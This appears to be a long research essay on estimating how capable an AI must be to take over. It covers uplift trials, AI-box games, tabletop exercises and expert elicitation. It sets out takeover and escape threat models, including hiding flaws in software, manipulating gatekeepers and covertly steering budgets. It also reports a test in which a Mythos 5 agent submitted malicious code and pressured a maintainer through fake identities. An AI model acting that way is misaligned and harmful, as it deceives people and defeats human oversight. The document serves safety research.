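*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet only. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

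Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for much higher success rates, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

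The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. People with AI did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI, and they did so about six days sooner.

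The failures show what can go wrong when people act on an AI's answers. In a DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and named the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but those requests were no more likely to be correct. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise a bad answer or tell what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to hold and move things. Participants who used the AI more did no better at growing cells.

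The trial also used models that are now old, starting with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and adding GPT-5 in the last weeks. Newer models probably make fewer factual mistakes, but it's unclear how much this would help someone who doesn't know which details to report. The novices also had a goal already and consulted the AI when they chose to, whereas an AI attempting a takeover would have to decide what people should do and keep them working on it.

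Experts are better at spotting wrong answers, but they can still misjudge how much an AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025), 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Those tools are out of date, so the slowdown may not hold now. The misjudgement matters more than the slowdown for an output-only AI, because it would have to rely on such people to report how its plan was going.

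### How execution errors add up

Suppose a plan has 50 necessary steps and the person following it carries out each one correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the person can retry each failed step once, with the same 95 per cent chance of success. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time, and the plan succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. Without retries, the person would have to make one-twentieth as many errors to do as well.

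A retry helps only if somebody notices the error in time. If q is the chance of noticing, a step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × q × 0.95.

| Chance of noticing an error | Success per step | Success of all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 8% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 26% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 55% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 70% |
| 100% | 99.75% | 88% |

Feedback from the person therefore matters as much as the quality of the plan. A flawless plan succeeds 8 per cent of the time if the person carrying it out misses every error, while a plan with an even chance of being sound succeeds 44 per cent of the time if the person catches every error.

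Retrying helps less when the same errors recur. METR found that GPT-5 never completed about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, however many times it ran. People who misunderstand an instruction may also misunderstand it again. If a third of the errors in the example would recur on a second try, the plan's chance of success falls from 88 to about 40 per cent, even if the person notices every error.

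Secrecy makes this problem worse for an AI attempting a takeover. People who don't know what a step is for can check only whether they followed the instruction, so they can't see that the step has failed or repair it themselves. For example, if the AI hides a flaw in a piece of software, the programmer who installs it won't know to report that the flaw doesn't work. The AI can ask indirect questions, but they give it less information and may arouse suspicion. Explaining the purpose would restore the feedback, but the AI would then need a willing accomplice.

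Real plans can often tolerate more mistakes than a chain of 50 steps. A good planner adds slack, avoids steps that people tend to get wrong, and includes checks that reveal a failure even to someone who doesn't understand it. A model that can rerun a command has little need for this planning skill, so the agent tests described above provide little evidence about it.

### A better test

A more direct test would give an AI a long project in which it sees only what people report and acts only through what they agree to do. The project could be to set up a small charity or business within three months on a fixed budget. The participants would have other commitments, would control the money, and could ignore any advice. The AI could not use the internet, see the accounts or start a conversation.

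Researchers could randomly assign teams to one of four conditions:

- The team works without AI.
- The team consults the output-only AI.
- The team consults an experienced human adviser through the same text channel.
- The same AI works as an agent, with its own email, browser and spending account.

The difference between the second and fourth conditions would show how much worse the AI does on a project that requires people to cooperate when it can't act directly. The human adviser would show how much of that loss comes from the channel itself. Participants in half of the output-only teams could fill in a short checklist after every step, so that comparing the two halves would measure the value of better feedback.

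For every recommendation, the researchers would record whether the team accepted it, carried it out correctly and reported the result accurately. They could then tell a bad plan from a good plan that nobody followed. Independent staff would have to check the final outcome, since an AI that depends on reports could look successful by encouraging people to send favorable ones. Hong and colleagues' experience also suggests scoring partial progress and running a large pilot first, because researchers can't distinguish the conditions if hardly any team reaches the goal.

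The test could also measure how far the AI can steer other people's money through advice alone. After telling all participants that their adviser might have a hidden aim, researchers could give the AI a harmless one, such as moving a fifth of the budget to a particular supplier, and measure the share it moved. Participants would be spending a research budget rather than their savings, so the result would probably overstate the AI's influence over money that people cared about.

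## What do role-play and red-team exercises reveal?

The persuasion and uplift trials measured one skill at a time, and nobody in them was trying to stop the AI. In a real takeover attempt, some people would be on guard and become more careful after every suspicious answer. Adversarial exercises include such opponents. In a red-team exercise, one group tries to defeat another group's defences. In a role-play exercise, people act out a situation that nobody could safely create.

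Exercises can also test whether the steps of a plan work together. Separate tests might find that an AI can often persuade an official to approve a piece of software and can often hide a flaw from a reviewer. But an official who finds the request odd may warn the reviewer, who then checks the software more carefully. Researchers would discover this only by testing both people together.

### The AI-box game

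The best-known exercise about output-only AI is the AI-box game, which Yudkowsky began in 2002. It grew out of a disagreement about keeping a dangerous AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Supporters of the idea said they could always refuse to let the AI out. Yudkowsky thought an AI far beyond human intelligence would make them want to let it out, and he offered to play the AI himself.

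One player is the "AI" and the other is the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. They exchange text messages for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper chooses to release the AI. Otherwise the gatekeeper wins and collects a small sum from the AI player, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. After those two games, Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules:

- The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story but can't offer real bribes or make real threats.
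- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The release must be voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed.
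- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out, so an imaginary cure for cancer works if the AI player says it does.
- Both players keep the conversation secret and reveal only the outcome, unless they agree otherwise.

The game therefore covers only the first step of one route, in which people give an AI more access. It leaves out another route, which might be easier, in which an AI hides a flaw in a design. Yudkowsky suggested variants that would fill some of these gaps, such as a committee of gatekeepers or a third-party judge who decides whether the gatekeeper has accepted a harmful gift, but said he didn't have time to try them.

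### Who has won?

Yudkowsky played his first two games against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. When Tuxedage, a forum user, described his own games in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* in 2013, he and Yudkowsky were the only AI players known to have won. Tuxedage later added a link to one further AI victory. He said that people had played a great many games and that AI wins were the exception.

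Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013, won one as gatekeeper and one as the AI later that year, and had lost two more by the end of September. He also wrote stricter rules, under which a gatekeeper can't do other things during the game or answer every message with a single letter. Even so, he thought the gatekeeper should win by default.

The effect of Tuxedage's AI on its gatekeeper wore off, as in the persuasion trials. The user who released the AI, SoundLogic, no longer agreed with the decision after thinking it over, and compared it to a phase that had lasted for some time.

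A forum user called Datawitch describes another defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch had been certain of beating a human opponent but gave in after about four hours. The players were housemates who knew each other well. They staked no money and did not announce the game publicly in advance, although Datawitch had told a few friends. Tuxedage advises against playing with friends, partly because a friend playing the AI can tailor arguments to the Gatekeeper, who also feels more sympathy. A real AI might have similar advantages over someone who confided in it every day.

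Other gatekeepers have won without much trouble. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Several people who commented on Datawitch's account were sure they would win, and two offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get them to release the AI.

One commenter, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered whether people fail to report wins that seem predictable. If gatekeepers' wins go unreported for this reason, the AI player's success rate could look much higher than it is. Suppose the AI player wins four of 40 games, or 10 per cent. If players report all four of those wins but only a quarter of the other 36 games, readers will see four AI wins in 13 games, or 31 per cent.

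### What a human win can show

If the accounts are honest, talking some gatekeepers into releasing the AI does not take superhuman intelligence. This is informative because many people found it hard to imagine any argument that could persuade them. Datawitch thinks even one AI win is enough to show this, because the rules heavily favour the gatekeeper.

Estimating the threshold requires a success rate, which the games can't provide. Even with a complete record of ten games and two AI wins, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 3 to 56 per cent. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

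The gatekeepers were also an unusual group. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. This rules out people who expect to lose, but it favours those who enjoy long arguments about AI. One commenter on Tuxedage's post suspected that such people take clever arguments too seriously and that most of the population would be harder to persuade. An organisation could choose stubborn gatekeepers if it knew how to recognise them.

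Secrecy makes the wins hard to interpret, because without a transcript outsiders can't rule out a real bribe, or a gatekeeper who gave in to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky made the rule because he thought readers would say the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them, when a different one might have. Datawitch adds that the players would have spoken less freely if they had expected to publish the log. Someone can still check a game without publishing it. One forum user read the log of SoundLogic's game and confirmed that it followed the rules. A commenter on Datawitch's account suggested that a trusted reader could answer a few set questions, such as whether the AI player offered a real reward.

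The most serious weakness is that gatekeepers know they are talking to a human and that nothing bad will happen if they "release" that person. Datawitch accepts that this makes the AI player's task easier, but points out that the task is also harder because the gatekeeper has to hold out for only a few hours, the AI can't escape without permission, and the person playing it is not superintelligent. A real AI could also offer a cure that worked, whereas the gatekeeper in the game gains nothing from an imaginary one. The game therefore removes the main reasons to refuse and to agree, and nobody knows which matters more.

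### Why don't prisoners talk their way out?

Critics of the game compare it to prison. One commenter on Datawitch's account argued that prisoners and guards play the core of the game a million times a day, and that the prisoners almost always lose. In prison the stakes are real, the guards know what the prisoners want, and the sample is enormous. The critics conclude that people can contain a human-level intelligence if they build a system to do so.

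A hospital worker replied that escapes are not so rare and recalled two alerts about prisoners who had got away from their escorts during treatment. But evading an escort is different from persuading one, so the alerts do little to answer the comparison. A better reply is that very few conversations between prisoners and guards are escape attempts, so the million a day greatly overstates the number of trials. Prisoners also have only human abilities, so their failures can't show what a more capable AI would achieve.

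The gatekeeper in the game also has sole authority and faces no punishment, whereas a guard who frees a prisoner risks going to prison and usually has to get past locks, colleagues and records. A prison gains little from releasing a prisoner, while a company might earn more from an AI by relaxing the restrictions on it.

Prisons are therefore good evidence that institutions can resist persuasion, but weaker evidence that the individuals who work in them can. The AI-box game tests an individual without an institution, so it is closer to a laboratory where one employee could release an AI after a private conversation. A laboratory that required several people to agree independently would be closer to a prison.

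### Tabletop exercises with AI advisers

In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, companies and other groups as a scenario unfolds. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, offers one alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. A participant plays the AIs, which may have goals that conflict with those of their developers. The exercise is better than the AI-box game for studying the adviser route, because many people consult AIs while competing with each other.

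The available findings come mainly from players' own accounts, and one player has described two games with opposite results. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed this to China having less computing power and influence, and little to offer the US in return for a pause. Two games are too few to rule out chance, but they illustrate how much the capability an AI needs to take over might depend on who is in charge of the defences.

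The player concluded that AIs could take over through persuasion once they were very good at it, even if not yet superhuman. By then, everyone with power would need an AI adviser to keep up with their rivals, and the AIs could exploit any conflict between these people. The player also noticed a variant in which the AI never breaks a rule. An AI might obey its developer's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave, while influencing the people who write it. They might then revise it until it suited the AI's own values.

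Much of this outcome follows from the rules of the exercise. Its AIs come to outperform people at every remote job, but the person playing them can't give superhuman advice, so the participants have to assume how well the advice works. The player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercise. The AIs also have computing power and money, which an output-only AI would lack. The exercise doesn't independently confirm the adviser route described earlier, because the post it came from used the exercise's assumptions about AI ability.

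RAND, a US research organisation, has run a related series of exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played a committee of senior US security officials and recommended how the government should respond. This kind of exercise can reveal confusion about who should act or which powers they have. It can't measure how capable an AI must be to cause the crisis, because the exercise starts with the crisis already under way.

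### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks. The agent was trying to solve a security challenge, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

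The refusal shows that people can catch a current model's malicious code even when the model argues back, but a single attempt is almost no evidence of how often they would. Even an agent that could fool 95 per cent of maintainers would have a 5 per cent chance of being refused in a single attempt.

The maintainer also had help from a computer science student, who had posted a warning that the code would install malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent argued with the student from one account and supported its own arguments from another, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The gatekeeper in the AI-box game can't get this kind of help. AISI nevertheless judged that in several of the cases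 it investigated, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

This AI was an agent, so the incident is only indirect evidence about output-only AI. An output-only AI would have needed a person to open the accounts and post the code. But that person might have been a programmer whom other developers already trusted, who had asked the AI for the code and didn't know it was malicious. The maintainer might then have had less reason to be suspicious.

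### How an exercise could inform a threshold

Researchers could learn more from the AI-box game by having real models play the AI and repeating it many times. They would vary the AI's strength, the channel's width and the gatekeepers' training, and record how often each combination led to a release. The rates in this table are invented and follow the S-shaped curve from the earlier worked example. Training the gatekeepers and narrowing the channel each make a release one unit harder.

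| Strength of the AI | Free text, untrained gatekeepers | Free text, trained gatekeepers | Narrow channel, trained gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 5% |

If p is 10 per cent, the threshold for a release is a strength of about 1.8 with untrained gatekeepers and 2.8 with trained ones. Combining training with a narrower channel raises it to 3.8, which is beyond the strongest AI in the test. The 3.8 figure would be reliable only if the curve kept the same shape for stronger models. After release, an AI would still have to complete the other steps of a takeover.

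Low success rates take many games to measure. If an AI fails in all of n independent games, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Researchers would need 29 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 10 per cent or more, and 299 to rule out 1 per cent or more. At two hours a game, 299 games would take about 600 hours and fill only one cell of the table. By comparison, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about AI races between countries and companies, logged almost 200 hours of play in 43 games over four years.

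The exercise would also have to give gatekeepers a reason to release some AIs, because otherwise they could win by ignoring everything the AI wrote. Researchers could make some of the AIs honest and others hostile, pay gatekeepers a bonus for releasing an honest one, and fine them for releasing a hostile one. They would then record both wrongful refusals and wrongful releases. Similarly, a company could make an AI safe by never using its answers, but it would get nothing from the AI.

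Anthropic has already compared models in a fixed situation by replaying the maintainer incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of its replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0 to 13 per cent. These figures measure the models' propensity to attack, not their chance of success. To measure the chance of success, the exercise would need people who could accept or refuse the code, and it would have to allow for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

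Researchers could also use Yudkowsky's committee variant to measure whether human safeguards fail together, as they might for the three officials in the earlier example. They could run the game with three gatekeepers who can't communicate, three who discuss the decision, and three who all ask the same AI for advice. The closer the AI's success rate against a group came to its rate against a single gatekeeper, the less protection the second and third gatekeepers would add.

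## What do experts estimate, and how are they asked?

None of the tests and exercises described so far measures a complete takeover, so anyone who wants a probability has to rely partly on judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect numerical judgements from several specialists and combine them. It shows what they believe and how far they disagree, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

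### The IDEA protocol

Several studies of AI risk use a procedure called IDEA, which stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". It grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question, consults any sources they like, and privately writes down a first estimate.
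2. *Discuss.* The experts see one another's estimates under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true figure high or low.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second and final estimate.
4. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically, usually by taking the average.

The discussion lets the experts share evidence and find out whether they all read the question the same way. It isn't meant to produce agreement. In one exercise, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts first answered 0.5 or less, but the other answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

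For most quantities, each expert gives four numbers in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The extremes come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it, whereas starting with the extremes makes them think about how the answer could be surprisingly low or high.

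The confidence level makes the ranges comparable. One expert may give a range that she thinks has a 60 per cent chance of containing the truth, while another gives one he is 90 per cent sure of. The organisers rescale both to a common level, such as 80 per cent. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best guess, C the expert's confidence and S the common level, the new limits are

B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C.

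Suppose an expert gives a low estimate of 20, a high estimate of 50 and a best estimate of 30, with 60 per cent confidence in the range. When the organisers convert this to 80 per cent confidence, her range widens to about 17 to 57. They let experts choose the confidence level first because people are less overconfident when they choose it themselves than when someone tells them to give, say, an 80 per cent range.

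Hemming and colleagues don't ask for the fourth number when the question is about the probability of a single event, because people would have to say how sure they are about how sure they are. A question about the probability of takeover would use this shorter form.

There is some evidence that the procedure works. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to estimate 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, then scored the estimates once the results were in. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved on the first. Estimates about takeover can't be scored this way, so their credibility would have to rest on exercises like this one.

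### Turning test scores into probabilities

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has used the protocol to ask experts what a score on an AI test implies about a real attack. Its pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used a scenario in which a criminal group tricks its way into a large company's computer network, installs malware, and steals data or money. The experts judged only one step, whether the group would succeed in creating and deploying the malware. They started from a 25 per cent chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

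The researchers described the AI's ability using five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5½ hours to solve these five. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the AI could solve, then estimated the group's chance of success with that AI's help. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including five for discussion.

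SaferAI invited 20 experts in AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted and seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded responses from two who misunderstood what they were estimating. The combined estimates were 30 to 35 per cent for models of that time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40 to 65 per cent for a model that had mastered the benchmark.

Those ranges conceal a split. The experts had worked in two separate groups, and the table shows the final estimates in each.

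| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

From the third row on, the published estimates come from three people in group A and two in group B. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve difficult problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware is messier than a self-contained puzzle and that few people know how to use a model well. Both arguments are reasonable, and they resemble the dispute over whether METR's time horizons apply to ordinary work.

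Members of each group ended up with similar estimates, which were far from the other group's. When a panel agrees, its members may therefore have accepted the same argument without reaching the right answer. If SaferAI had put all its experts in a single group, readers might never have learned how much the result depended on which argument the group accepted.

The experts' estimates in the table can also be turned into a threshold, which here is how capable the AI must be for this step to have an even chance of success. Group A's estimates cross 50 per cent somewhere between the two-hour and four-hour puzzles. Group B's never reach 50 per cent, so their threshold lies beyond the hardest puzzle they considered. Averaging all five people's estimates puts the threshold just above the four-hour puzzle, which matches neither group's view.

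The specialists were judging one familiar step and had been given a baseline. If each step of a six-step plan had a 72 per cent chance of success, which is about group A's average for the hardest puzzle, the plan would succeed 14 per cent of the time. At group B's 38 per cent, it would succeed 0.3 per cent of the time. The gap between the groups is about 1.4 units on the scale of the earlier worked example. This is larger than the effect of restricting an AI to output, so it would hide that effect.

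Some of the disagreement came from details the question left out. Experts wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75 to 30 per cent after the discussion. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their answers with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

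### Fifty estimates from each expert

Later in 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by SaferAI and its collaborators, extended the method to complete attacks. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model covers the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they cause.

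The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They were asked to estimate ten quantities for a ransomware attack on a small business, at each of five levels of AI capability. A full set was 50 estimates per person, each with a range and written reasons. A study like this takes weeks or months. The human panel covered only this scenario, and the researchers used a language model to produce estimates for all nine scenarios.

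The experts disagreed much more about open-ended numbers, such as how many attackers there would be, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about those numbers grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This matters for takeover because the threshold in the worked example depended heavily on the number of attempts, which is the kind of number the experts disagreed about most.

The experts' stated uncertainty was also uneven. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was three times lower than the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

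### Language models as the panel

Panels of this kind are expensive. A risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes replacing the experts with copies of a language model. Each of five copies has a different role, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. The copies write estimates and reasons, another copy summarises these without saying which copy wrote what, and the panel then revises its answers.

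The researchers first tested the method on questions with known answers. The panel used other agents' results to predict an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark. For the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise, so the accuracy had depended on the models' prior knowledge of the systems.

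Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's pilot. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The closer match mostly shows that the model's estimates followed group A's argument, so if group B was right, those estimates were wrong too. The Opus 4.1 panel gave still higher estimates, nearly 13 points from group A's on average.

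In SaferAI's own comparison on its ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were also close to the humans', differing by no more than 6 per cent on average, but their open-ended estimates were sometimes 70 per cent lower than the humans'. These differences accumulated, and in some cases the humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

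Five copies of one model with different job titles are also less varied than five people. Before discussion, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per question between roles and by 4.8 between underlying models. After discussion, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. A narrow spread within one model's panel is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is.

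The main advantage of a simulated panel is that researchers can rerun it. In the ransomware study, the models gave strangely low figures for ransom payments. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the payment by the chance that a victim pays, although the question was only about the size of a payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the estimates moved much closer to the humans'. Organisers could use simulated panels this way to find faults in a question before putting it to people.

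AI models would be a poor choice for making the final estimate of a takeover threshold. Lorenz and Fritz found the largest disagreements far from known baselines. For example, when they repeated a study of rising sea levels, the two models' central estimates for 2300 under high warming differed by a factor of 2.6. Takeover is even further from anything on record. There is also a conflict of interest, because an AI that wanted to take over would benefit if people set the threshold too high.

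### What would change for takeover?

SaferAI designed its risk modeling method to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but has tested it extensively only in cybersecurity (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). The researchers don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up through knock-on effects, such as disruption of the labour market. The adviser route to takeover, in which people hand over power little by little, may be closer to that kind of harm than to a cyberattack.

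SaferAI could start from records of past attacks and ask how much AI adds to them. Organisers would also lack that kind of baseline for a takeover, because no person or group has ever gained lasting control over humanity. Experts would have to estimate the whole probability rather than a change in it.

The test scores would also be a weaker guide, because an output-only AI depends far more on manipulating people than a criminal group does. SaferAI had no suitable benchmark for manipulation, so it tied even the steps that involve it to scores on hacking tasks. Persuasion trials could supply some of the missing scores, but experts would still have to guess how likely an AI that can shift opinion by 13 points is to persuade an official to give up the power to overrule it.

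No single profession covers the whole subject. People who review critical software could judge whether a hidden flaw would get through, and former ministers could judge how officials treat their advisers, but each would need to make estimates conditional on steps outside their own field. Estimating four routes of six steps each at five levels of capability would also take 120 questions. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 in a day of face-to-face work, so each expert would need six to eight days.

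### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known expert estimate of takeover risk avoids this workload by using a few very large steps. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 whether AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each condition a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
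| People become able to build highly capable AI agents that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
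| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. A year later, he raised this figure to more than 10 per cent, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. When he announced the work in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he called his views "rough, unstable".

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews. Some reviewers' overall estimates were below 1 per cent, while that of Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was above 77 per cent. He gave an 85 per cent chance that such systems would arrive by 2070, then merged the remaining conditions into two and gave each 95 per cent. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and thought that many things would have to go right together for humanity to survive.

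Modest disagreements at each step can produce much of this spread. If all six conditions were equally likely, a probability of 61 per cent for each would give an overall probability of 5 per cent, 68 per cent would give 10 per cent, and 96 per cent would give 78 per cent.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, also asked superforecasters how likely Carlsmith's conditions were and when AI would reach human level, as described in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Superforecasters have an excellent record of predicting world events, but mostly on questions with answers within a few years. There is little evidence about how well they do on technical subjects or over decades.

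Carlsmith's total is the probability of an event by a given date, not a takeover threshold, so it depends on how fast AI develops, whether companies deploy it, and whether it seeks power. Two people could agree exactly on how capable an AI must be to take over and still give totals that differ fourfold, if one put the chance of such systems by 2070 at 80 per cent and the other at 20 per cent.

Only the fifth condition resembles the probability in the threshold's definition, which assumes that the AI attempts a takeover. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for that condition is an average over all the systems people might have built by 2070, so it doesn't show how the chance would change with the systems' skill. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) shortens the argument to four claims. The first is that some AI systems will be "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk",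 which implies a threshold but leaves it unspecified.

The estimate also concerns agents, and simply lowering it would not make it fit an output-only AI. Restricting a system to output would make the fifth condition less likely to be met, but it might make people more likely to deploy the system, since they would probably think it safer.

### What forecasting panels disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. They looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the risk. The institute reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* that the two groups had largely different cruxes.

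The worried group's most important cruxes were about alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. The sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group. Similarly, the two groups in SaferAI's pilot drew different conclusions from identical puzzles, and a higher test score will not settle the argument if people disagree about what it means.

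The groups disagreed less about longer periods, and results from a tournament that the institute began in 2022 show a similar pattern. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01 per cent among superforecasters and 0.35 per cent among specialists, a 35-fold difference. By 2100, the medians were about 2 and 12 per cent, roughly a sixfold difference. Mass death and takeover are different events, so these figures can't be used as estimates of takeover.

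Forecasters in that tournament generally underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks. This kind of error matters more for an estimate like Carlsmith's than for a threshold, because a threshold concerns what an AI of a given ability could do, not when it will arrive. But experts can also misjudge what an ability leads to, and someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve could still overestimate how much each improvement will matter. In the biology trial, experts greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed.

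### A question about output-only AI

None of these panels asked how capable an output-only AI would have to be. SaferAI's pilot even let the experts assume that the criminals could use the model as a chatbot or connect it to tools, so its results can't separate the two. A survey could ask the question directly:

> An AI answers written questions from 100 million people for two years. It cannot run code, contact anyone or start a conversation, and it remembers nothing between conversations. People may use its answers however they like, including by running code it writes. Its operators check one answer in every thousand and can switch it off within an hour. They do not know that it chooses its answers to gain lasting control over humanity, as far as its skills allow. What is the probability that, ten years after it starts answering, it has control that people cannot reverse? Give the lowest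 plausible value, then the highest, then your best guess.

Each expert would answer for several levels of AI skill. In the example levels below, all the skills rise together so that the answer can be a single point on a scale.

| Level | Persuasion | Longest project it can plan through other people | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As good as champion debaters | A week | A competent professional |
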